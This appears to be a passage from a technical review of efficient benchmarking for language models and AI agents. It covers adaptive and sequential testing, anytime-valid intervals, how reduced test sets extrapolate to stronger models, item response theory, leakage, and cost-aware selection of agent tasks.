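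The adaptive method's lead over the fixed set was small, and each method did better on four of the nine combinations. The lead was larger when the models came from families absent from the source data (0.76 against 0.63). In that setting, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order on one question-answering dataset, while the adaptive method still ordered most pairs correctly.

The paper also reports 99% accuracy on confident predictions, but this excludes the 51% of pairs that the method declared ties. The full test failed to separate only 26% of pairs. Stopping early used 32% fewer questions than giving every model the same number of adaptively chosen questions, and lowered $\tau$ by 0.03. Preparing the question bank took the equivalent of 68 full tests, so the method yields a net saving after about 70 model evaluations.

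### Flash-HELM

A tester can also vary the number of questions without choosing them adaptively. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, reasoned that a leaderboard's users care which model comes first but care little whether a weak model is 28th or 31st. Their method, Flash-HELM, ranks a new model against those already on HELM, starting with 20 examples per scenario and moving up to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them.

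After each stage, it checks whether the model could still belong to a higher tier. The tiers are rank 1, ranks 2 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 to 19, and 20 and below. Suppose ranks based on 20 examples can be wrong by six places. A model in 30th place is then 24th at best, still in the bottom tier, so testing stops. A model in 23rd place could be 17th, so it goes on to the next stage.

Perlitz and colleagues tried this on seven models they had not used in designing it. The ranks were close to those from the full benchmark and took up to 200 times less computation. The method reduces computation least for the top-ranked models, and even a full run may not rank these reliably, because neighbouring models often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues resampled as many examples as HELM contains.

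### Why repeated checking misleads

An ordinary 95% confidence interval, roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, misses the true value 5% of the time if it is checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who checks after every question and stops at the first significant result will be wrong more often, because each check is another chance to find a false difference. If two models are equally good, five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of finding a false difference from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of questions, the tester is certain to find one eventually, which *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes as sampling "to a foregone conclusion".

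*AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating poker-playing agents, simulated 2,000 tests of up to 5,000 hands each, with results adjusted so that there was no true advantage. Continuously checking an ordinary confidence interval produced a false claim of superiority in 61% of the tests, and half of these false claims came within 59 hands.

The danger is greatest when the tester stops because one model is ahead. Stopping when an interval is narrow enough is safer, since the width depends much less on which model is ahead. Balkır and colleagues use the riskier kind of rule. They apply the same threshold after every question without correcting for the number of checks, and they treat each pair of models separately. With five equally good models, and so four neighbouring pairs, a 5% risk of wrongly finding a difference in each pair gives about an 18% risk of at least one such error, even before accounting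 for repeated checks.

### Planning the checks in advance

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to end a trial early. One solution is to fix the number of checks beforehand and require stronger evidence at each. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. With five checks, a threshold of about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the total risk at 5%. If testing runs to the end, the interval is 23% wider than with a single check at the end.

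Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this to language models that also take images. They combine it with six rules for stopping:

| Rule | Testing stops when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | the difference between two models is significant |
| Equivalence | the difference lies within a margin too small to matter |
| Precision | the interval around a score is narrow enough |
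| Threshold | the score is clearly above or below a required level |
| Futility | a worthwhile difference has become unlikely |
| Diminishing returns | more questions hardly narrow the interval |

The experiments replayed the results of 206 models on 14,400 questions from several datasets. Estimating a model's score to within 3 points took about 15% of the questions, within 2 points about 30%, and within 1.5 points about half. Going from 8,000 questions to all 14,400 only narrowed the full width of the interval from 2.9 points to 2.7. It would have fallen to about 2.2 if the width were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The overall score gives every dataset equal weight, so the smallest datasets contribute much of the uncertainty, and adding questions from the large ones does little to reduce it.

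Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When the gap between two models' scores exceeded 2 points, early stopping usually skipped at least 60% of the questions. When it was below 1.2 points, the method typically ran through the whole benchmark without deciding which model was better. Counting any gap under 2 points as a tie let the method stop early on many of those close pairs too.

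A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method separated 76%. The comparison is unfair because the sequential method could continue through all 14,400 questions. Its real advantage is that a tester doesn't have to guess in advance which pairs are easy.

Arviv and colleagues needed 50% of the questions to measure every model to within 2 points, but 30% overall when they dropped any model that was clearly below 60 points.

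### Intervals that hold at any time

Pocock's method requires a schedule, but an anytime-valid interval, also called a confidence sequence, remains valid however often the tester looks at the results and whatever the reason for stopping. The chance that it ever excludes the true value during the test is at most 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) applied the idea to A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a website or product.

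One way to build such an interval is by imaginary betting. For each candidate score $m$, the tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model's true score is $m$. After each randomly drawn question, the money multiplies by

$$1+\lambda\,(x-m)$$

where $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true score really is $m$, the game is fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester therefore strikes out any candidate against which the bets have reached $20, and the candidates that remain form the interval.

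With $m = 50\%$ and $\lambda = 1$, a right answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. Eight right answers in a row turn $1 into $25.63, which rules out 50%. For a candidate of 80%, the same run turns $1 into only $4.30, so 80% is not ruled out.

In the poker simulation, one interval of this general type led to no false claims in 2,000 tests. Another, whose guarantee is only approximate and requires large samples, led to 208, so an interval labelled "anytime-valid" is not necessarily safe early in a test.

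These intervals are normally wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size, but a tester who sets a maximum sample size can avoid much of the extra width. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, show how to turn any valid test of $N$ observations into one that allows early stopping and still gives the same verdict after all $N$ observations. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, assume there is no real difference and compute at each step the probability that the full test would find one, given the results so far. Testing stops when this probability is high enough. For example, if the full test has a 4.5% risk of a false alarm and the tester stops at a probability of 90%, the overall risk is at most 0.045/0.9 = 5%.

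#### Combining the two ideas

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to choose questions adaptively while keeping an anytime-valid interval. Their method uses earlier models' results to make a prediction for every question, and favours questions expected to shrink the interval fastest. A wrong prediction makes the interval shrink more slowly but doesn't invalidate it.

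One study simulated five kinds of new model on 500 questions and counted how many questions it took for the interval to narrow to a chosen width. No rule for picking questions was best in all five cases, and picking at random was competitive in every case with the betting method. Intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones.

Random drawing does well partly because uneven selection limits how large the bets can be. A question with a small chance of selection gets a large weight when it is drawn, so one surprising answer could push the money below zero unless the bet is small. For a candidate score of 50%, the largest bet allowed in favour of a higher score is 0.67 with random drawing, but 0.05 if some questions have only a twentieth of their normal chance of selection. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that their program is a heuristic without the full guarantee,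 because it checks only a grid of candidate scores. Its coverage in simulations was still consistent with 95%.

### Delays, different tests and close models

In an adaptive test, the tester must mark each answer before choosing the next question. If an agent task takes half an hour, 100 tasks in sequence take 50 hours, while a tester with enough machines could run 1,000 at once in half an hour. Working in batches shortens the wait but makes each choice less informed. Arviv and colleagues checked their results only after every 100 questions, an interval that suits a stopping rule better than question-by-question selection.

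Models also take different tests, which Ling and colleagues note complicates direct comparison and makes results harder to reproduce. They recommend logging each model's complete path through the questions. Two models that answered different questions can be compared only through the IRT formula, so errors in the estimated difficulties become errors in the ranking. Fluid Benchmarking has a particular problem with a model stronger than all its source models, because the test soon moves to the questions that no source model solved, and the formula gives all of these the same difficulty.

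Separating two models with similar accuracy takes many questions under any stopping rule. If both models are about 80% accurate and their results are unrelated, an ordinary confidence interval rules out a tie after about 120 questions when the measured gap is 10 points, about 3,100 when it is 2 points, and about 12,300 when it is 1 point. These numbers don't allow for repeated checks, and they are usually lower when both models answer the same questions.

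## Whether reduced test sets still work for newer models

Testers choose a reduced test set by looking at which questions older models got wrong, then use it to test newer models. The main objection to these sets is that much better models, which are often the ones testers most want to measure, may fail on different questions.

### Two ways to check a reduced test set

Researchers usually check a reduced test set on models set aside at random. With results for 100 models, they might use 75 as source models and predict the scores of the other 25. Most of those 25 fall between slightly better and slightly worse source models, so the method only has to interpolate. It may also learn from models released after the ones it predicts, which no tester can do in practice.

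A stricter check is to predict results only for models that are newer or stronger than every source model. This requires extrapolation, and a method that interpolates well may not extrapolate well. For example, Helm and colleagues' mathematical guarantees for their prediction method assume that new and old models come from the same distribution.

### What happens with stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results for 83 to 448 models on each. Most benchmarks came from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and one was ImageNet, an image collection. In the main experiments, each new model ran on only 50 questions or images.

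For interpolation, they picked three quarters of the models at random as source models and predicted the scores of the rest. For extrapolation, they used the lowest-scoring half as source models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points. AIPW is the correction they propose.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
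|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On similar models, simple regression on a random sample beat gp-IRT, and searching through 10,000 samples for a better one added little. On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Increasing the sample from 50 to 200 questions more than halved the error of the plain average but hardly helped the regression.

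An extreme example shows how an error can persist however many questions the tester adds. Suppose no source model solves 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. Regression gives those 400 questions no weight, because the source models' results on them never differ. A new model then solves 300 of them and all of the other 600, for a true score of 90%. A source model that solved all of the other 600 would have scored 60%, so the regression predicts about 60% for the new model. A random sample would give about 90%.

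Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how closely each new model's right and wrong answers matched those of the source models, after allowing for matches expected by chance. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. For nearly all the methods except the plain average, the methods' errors tended to be larger when the new model was less similar to the source models.

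### Tying predictions to a random sample

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It uses predictions only to correct a random sample for being unusually easy or hard:

1. Run the new model on a random sample of questions.
2. Fit a regression on the sample that predicts the new model's result on each question from the source models' results on it.
3. Use the regression to predict the new model's result on every question in the benchmark.
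4. Add the difference between the average prediction for the whole benchmark and the average prediction for the sample to the model's actual score on the sample.

The formula in the paper simplifies to

$$\hat y = \bar s_C + \left(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_C\right)$$

where $\bar s_C$ is the model's score on the sample $C$, $\bar g_C$ is the average prediction for the sample, and $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ is the average prediction for the whole benchmark. If the model gets 80% of the sample right, and the predictions average 80% for the sample and 76% for the benchmark, the sample was probably too easy and the estimate is 76%.

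An error that shifts every prediction by the same amount cancels out. If the source models' results don't help predict the new model's results, the predictions are all about the same, so the estimate is close to the plain average. The estimate approaches the true score as the sample grows, even if the predictions are poor.

On stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it lowered the error by only 12.6% on average. A tester could get about the same improvement by running 30% more random questions. With 200 questions, the advantage fell to 2.3%.

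Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even on similar models. Their averages support this only for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 with AIPW on 50 questions. On similar models, the error was 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.7 with the best regression method on 50.

### Better selection helps only with similar models

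Bowyer and colleagues' method, mRMR with kernel ridge regression, is partly a response to these results. On similar models, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for a search through 10,000 random samples followed by ridge regression. Careful selection can therefore improve on the simple baselines, but their appendix shows that the advantage disappears with stronger models.

They repeated the extrapolation test on seven benchmarks, using 10% of the questions and 30 source models from the lower half. In the table, errors are in percentage points and $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation.

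| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | $\tau$, similar models | $\tau$, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With stronger models, mRMR put about 24% of pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as the plain average did. When the source models came from the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half, there was no gap between them and the top 30%, but mRMR's error was still 7.6 points.

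New model families were much less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues left out all models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama, and predicted their scores, mRMR's error stayed at 1.5 points. A reduced set therefore seems safe for comparing checkpoints or variants of a model whose abilities are within the range of the source models. For a model expected to beat all of them, a random sample is safer, and AIPW can improve the estimate slightly if earlier results are available.

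Splitting models by strength only approximates splitting them by date, since many new models are small or cheap and no better than older ones. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) tests predictions directly on later systems and reports that its reduced benchmark transferred to them "only partly". Some predictions were worse than guessing the average score, though the small number of systems and gaps in their records also contributed to the errors.

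In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) reports better results from choosing whole benchmarks by applying facility location to the correlations between their scores. On models released later, this method stayed at or near the top of the selection methods he compared. However, even the top-ranked method can still make large errors.

### Doubts about item response theory

In both extrapolation tests, gp-IRT lost much less accuracy than regression, probably because its formula allows for abilities above those of the source models and it uses a weighted average of the new model's actual results. But it still did slightly worse than a random sample, and its predictions depend on estimates of each question's difficulty, which may be unreliable.

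Educational tests typically have many candidates and few questions, while a language-model benchmark may have thousands of questions and results from only a few dozen models. Suppose 30 models answer a question of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1.5. Even if the tester knew every model's ability exactly, the estimated difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.3, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Models also tend to form clusters of similar ability, whereas many IRT programs assume that abilities follow a bell curve.

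In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. They used three versions of the IRT formula to generate results with known abilities and difficulties, then tested how well four estimation tools recovered those values. The older tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable estimates of question properties and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. One of the four tools was a type of neural network that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had used in *Lost in Benchmarks?* to analyse 41,871 questions and build smaller benchmarks.

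The simulated models followed an IRT formula exactly, so the experiment tested only whether the tools could find the right values. Real models may not follow the formula at all. In Helm and colleagues' tests on HELM with eight questions per task, the IRT method had an average error of 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.092 for the plain score on those questions.

More elaborate IRT models can be even less stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) describes an attempt to explain the difficulty of MMLU's 14,042 questions by their features. Running the fitting program for longer reversed two of the nine estimated differences between subject areas, so the paper omits those estimates from its findings.

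*Position* (2025), a paper on how to define a model's capability, points out that an ability estimate can also disagree with accuracy even when the fit is perfect. Take four questions of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. A model that gets only the first two right has an estimated ability of 0.86, and one that gets only the other two right has −0.86, although both have an accuracy of 50%. Testers should therefore state whether they are ranking models by estimated ability or by predicted score.

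### Saturation and renewal

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. Easy questions stop being useful first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, so the share of questions that still distinguish between models shrinks as models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, older and more frequently cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Whether questions were open-ended or multiple-choice made no meaningful difference to saturation.

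A reduced set can saturate before the benchmark it represents if most of its questions are of medium difficulty, as in the sets mRMR chooses. The table shows what happens to a set of 50 questions, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, as models improve.

| Model's ability | Chance of a right answer | Standard error of the ability estimate | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.19 |
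|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.19 | 50 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.44 | about 280 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.90 | about 1,150 |

Ling and colleagues recommend testing reduced sets on newly released models and replacing questions when the set covers the benchmark less well or no longer separates models. This requires running some new models on the whole benchmark. Suppose a tester has a set of 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000 and runs every fifth new model on the whole benchmark. Five models then answer 1,200 questions in total instead of 5,000. That is 76% fewer, compared with 95% fewer if all five ran only the reduced set. The full run lets the tester measure how wrong the predictions have become and provides a newer source model.

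If the whole benchmark is saturated, choosing different questions from it won't help much. Developers may also stop publishing results on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, though developers may also omit scores because of cost or marketing. Testers who rely on public results may therefore lack recent source models for older benchmarks.

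### Close models and small categories

A reduced set can rank most models correctly and still reverse two similar ones. Suppose a medical benchmark has 950 general questions and 50 about drug doses, and the reduced set measures performance on the general questions perfectly. The selection method left out the dosing questions because, in the source models' results, skill at dosing closely followed general skill.

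| Model | General questions | Dosing questions | Full score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 91.9% | 92% |
| B | 84% | 30% | 81.3% | 84% |
| C | 82% | 90% | 82.4% | 82% |
| D | 70% | 66% | 69.8% | 70% |
| E | 54% | 50% | 53.8% | 54% |

The average error is only 0.7 points, and nine of the ten pairs of models are in the right order, which gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.8. But the prediction wrongly puts B ahead of C, so someone using it to choose between them would pick B, which gets 70% of the dosing questions wrong.

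Even the score on the full benchmark barely reflects B's weakness, because only 5% of the questions are about dosing. A random sample of 50 questions would contain two or three dosing questions on average, too few to measure that weakness. Measuring how well a model handles dosing requires a separate test of that category.

Choosing whole benchmarks carries a similar risk. Smola gives the example of a benchmark whose scores are unrelated to those of any other. Facility location tends to leave it out because running it would not help predict the rest. If it measures something important, the tester should run it anyway.

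Small categories don't always behave so differently. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' abilities in science and technology subjects and their abilities in other subjects. But this correlation compares two very broad groups of subjects across many models, so it doesn't rule out an unusual weakness in one topic or one new model.

The main comparisons provide little evidence about this problem because Zhang, Dorner and Hardt predicted only the overall average for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a third collection of tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish results for every question so that others can look for weak categories and for questions that measure something other than the intended ability.

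### When the short set leaks

Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by remembering the answers. This affects short test sets more, because each question counts for more of the score. If a model has memorised five answers that it would otherwise have got wrong, its score rises by 0.5 percentage points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and by 10 on a set of 50. Developers can also fit a model to a short set without training on it by repeatedly choosing the version or prompt that scores best on the same 50 questions.

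*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, has three parts to guard against leaks: a public validation set of 498 questions for developers, a private test set, and 672 reserve questions to replace the test set if it leaks. Thirteen models ranked almost identically on the public and private sets, so a new model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably seen the public questions. The comparison can't reveal a leak that affects both sets equally.

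Another defence is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench adds new problems every month from recent sources such as mathematics and programming competitions, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). But testers who choose among the new questions using the source models' mistakes must first run those models on them. With 30 source models and 200 new questions a month, that takes 6,000 runs a month. Drawing a new random sample for each test needs no source models and makes it harder to tune a model to particular questions, although models that answer different samples are harder to compare.

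## Testing agents and simulated systems where each run is expensive

When a single test is a long agent rollout or a drive through a simulated road network, it uses a noticeable part of the budget. Agent benchmarks are also small. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, shortened seven that originally had between 45 and 307 tasks, compared with 14,000 questions in MMLU. With so few tasks, large gaps between scores can be due to chance. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, compared agents on 48 software tasks and found that a 14.6-point gap between a run that cost $34.16 and one that cost $170.78 was not statistically significant.

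On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software tasks, Ndzomga found that the average cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the agent. An agent's results can also differ between attempts at the same task. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) found both successes and failures in about a third of the agent-task pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) cites results from a later version of Terminal-Bench in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 2.8.

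### Information per dollar

When prices differ this much, a tester should rank tasks by the information they provide per dollar. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving either of two kinds of task. The cheap kind costs $0.50 and has a discrimination of 1, so it provides 0.25 units of Fisher information. The expensive kind costs $5 and has a discrimination of 2, so it provides 1 unit. Ranking by information alone would put the expensive kind first, but the cheap kind provides more information per dollar (0.5 units compared with 0.2).

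| How the tester spends $20 | Information | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 expensive tasks | 4 units | 0.50 |
| 40 cheap tasks | 10 units | 0.32 |
| 10 cheap and 3 expensive tasks | 5.5 units | 0.43 |

The plan in the last row is best if the benchmark has only ten cheap tasks. If time limits the tester to four tasks, the expensive ones are better.

Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing agent tasks before running any, to see which found the most failures. They used published results from ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the most effective method had Claude Sonnet 5 rate each task on five kinds of difficulty, then chose the tasks with the highest totals. Choosing 100 of the 500 tasks this way exposed a median of 53 failures per agent, compared with 27 for random choice.

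But the difficult tasks cost $80 to run and the random ones $45. For $80, a tester could run about 178 random tasks and find about 49 failures. On SWE-bench Multilingual, running the tasks rated difficult found 26 failures for $61, while spending the same amount on random tasks would find about 31. Rating the tasks cost another $6 to $8 per benchmark, though later tests can reuse the ratings. The method is much more useful for saving time than for saving money.

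Ranking tasks by price alone can be worse than ignoring price. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, ran the cheapest tasks first on tau-bench, a set of customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telephone contracts. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full benchmark, but it never included enough tasks from all three areas and led to wrong conclusions about which agent was better.

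Price data can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one published run from its token records and got $41.76 instead of $489.29, because the published figure did not properly account for cached tokens.

### More tasks or more repeats

A tester with a fixed number of runs can try more tasks or repeat the same ones. The table applies the earlier formula for repeated questions to an agent with a 50% average success rate. The variance of its success rate between tasks is $B = 0.15$, and the average variance between attempts at the same task is $W = 0.10$.

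| How the tester uses 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 5.0 points |
| 50 tasks, twice each | 6.3 points |
| 25 tasks, four times each | 8.4 points |

New tasks are the better choice as long as they cost no more than repeats. If each new task also costs $s$ to build and check, and each run costs $r$, the best number of attempts per task is about

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{W\,s}{B\,r}}.$$

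If a task costs $20 to build and $2 per run, this gives 2.6 attempts per task. With $1,000, a tester could attempt 38 tasks three times each, with a standard error of 6.9 points, or 45 tasks once each, with a standard error of 7.5 points.

Repeating tasks is also the only way to gain precision once the tester has run every task in the benchmark. If the tester wants the agent's average success rate on only those 50 tasks and runs them all, differences between tasks add no error. The standard error is then 4.5 percentage points with one attempt per task and 3.2 with two.

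Extra runs are most useful on tasks with unpredictable results. In *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, 23 of the 42 tasks ran on four different layouts and the other 19 on one, for a total of 111 runs. The overall score varied less than when every task ran three times, which took 126 runs. If some tasks cost more to run than others, the number of runs for each task should be proportional to the standard deviation of its result divided by the square root of its cost per run. A task that costs four times as much per run as an equally unpredictable one should get half as many runs.

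The tester first has to find out which tasks are unpredictable, and a few attempts can be misleading. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that measured success rates differ between tasks partly because of chance.

Giving partial credit gets more information from each run. Conn used four published runs of each of 113 coding tasks for each of 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. He repeatedly drew one run per combination and measured how well each task's results correlated with the full benchmark scores. When he scored runs by the share of new software tests they passed, 22 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws, compared with 11 under pass-or-fail scoring.

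Conn's method, DeltaSelect, ranks tasks by this reliability and takes the highest-ranked ones that fit the budget. It is meant for comparing versions of one agent. In a case study, 13 evaluations cost $27.86 in total and helped reduce the agent's cost per evaluation from $4.18 to $1.75. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but a gain of this size was not statistically significant on such a short test.

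### How far agent benchmarks have been shortened

The EvalEval Coalition's review, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, takes its figure of 2 to 3.5 times for agents from Ndzomga's study. Ndzomga's method keeps only medium-difficulty tasks, those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The table compares the method's rankings with those from random sets of about the same size, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match.

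| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction | Correlation, filter | Correlation, random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 1.8 times | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 2.0 times | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 2.3 times | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 2.4 times | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 3.0 times | 0.90 | 0.78 |
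| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 3.2 times | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 3.3 times | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The reductions are therefore slightly smaller than the range given in the review. The filter clearly beat the average random set on three benchmarks and made little difference on the other four, although a single random set could do much worse than the average. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four suitable tasks out of 65.

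Agent benchmarks can't match the 100- to 200-fold savings on HELM, partly because they have so few tasks. A 100-fold reduction of a 50-task benchmark would leave less than one task. The filter also needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and a large jump in agents' ability can make the chosen tasks too easy.

Ndzomga recommends the filter for ranking agents, not for estimating their scores. When the tested agents used a scaffold absent from the earlier results, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but their predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. Asgari and colleagues tried a similar rule on SWE-bench Verified, selecting the 20% of tasks with success rates closest to 50%. The agents' plain scores on those tasks were off by a median of 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random tasks.

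The best method tested for estimating scores sorted tasks into categories, for instance by code repository and description length, and took one from each category in turn. Its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 points, and it had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. But on USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. The method always picks the same tasks, so one lucky or unlucky selection affects the results for every agent on a benchmark.

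Halving the number of tasks does not necessarily halve the cost. Srinivasan and Menzies found that an estimate based on medium-difficulty tasks was 20.4% below the full cost of SWE-bench Verified Mini. On the full SWE-bench Verified, however, Asgari and colleagues found that 100 medium-difficulty tasks cost $63, compared with $45 for 100 random ones. The results probably differ because harder tasks tend to cost more, and the agents in these studies failed most of the Mini tasks but solved most of the full set. Medium-difficulty tasks were therefore easier than average on Mini but harder than average on the full set.

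### How many tasks a decision needs

Testers often need to know only which of two agents is better. Huang replayed published results in random order to see how soon a partial test would give the same verdict as the full benchmark. After each batch, the method resamples the tasks replayed so far. It declares a winner only if at least 95% of the resamples agree and the replayed tasks include enough from each group, such as each code repository. Huang counted a test as long enough if wrong verdicts and verdicts based on too few groups were each at most 5%, and at most 25% of comparisons remained undecided.

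| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | Tasks | Share needed to find any lead | Share needed for a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 153 | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 6 | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | about 496 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | about 300 | more than 95% | 35% |

Undecided comparisons were the main obstacle. Using 25% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the method rarely gave a wrong verdict but left 94% of comparisons undecided.

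The method is probably too cautious near the end of a test, because the resampling ignores how few tasks remain. Suppose that after 285 of 300 tasks, agent A alone has solved 36 tasks and agent B alone has solved 24. About 7% of resamples would show no lead for A, so the comparison would stay undecided. But B could overtake A only if B alone solved at least 13 of the last 15 tasks. The shares of 90% and above therefore depend on this stopping rule as much as on the benchmarks.

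A team choosing among many agents can save more by dropping weak ones early. Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving, which spends the same amount on each candidate, drops the worse half and repeats. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it cost 6.6% as much as testing all 34 candidates fully. But the goal was lenient, because the method only had to succeed 80% of the time, and success meant choosing an affordable agent whose score was not significantly below that of the best affordable one. With 48 tasks, even large gaps often aren't statistically significant. The method also had access to the price of each run in advance, which a real tester wouldn't have.

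### Predicting which tasks an agent will fail

A tester could choose tasks better with a forecast of each result. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended item response theory to make such forecasts for coding agents. They gave the model and the scaffold separate abilities and added them together:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-\beta_{\text{task}})}}$$

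For a new task, they estimated the difficulty $\beta$ from its description, the state of the code repository, the tests that check the answer, and a correct solution. One language model turned this material into an embedding, another rated it on 15 scales, and a regression estimated $\beta$ from the embedding and the ratings. The method reduces the number of runs, but it doesn't reduce labelling because each new task still needs tests and a correct solution.

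The table shows how well the forecasts separated successes from failures on new tasks, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The baseline gives an agent the same forecast for every task, and the last column uses difficulties estimated from actual results.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Difficulty from actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
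| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

Task descriptions alone contain much of this information. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the description scored 0.786, and ratings based on all the material scored 0.845. On Terminal-Bench, the extra material raised the score by only 0.01. Forecasts for an entirely new benchmark were weaker, scoring 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO.

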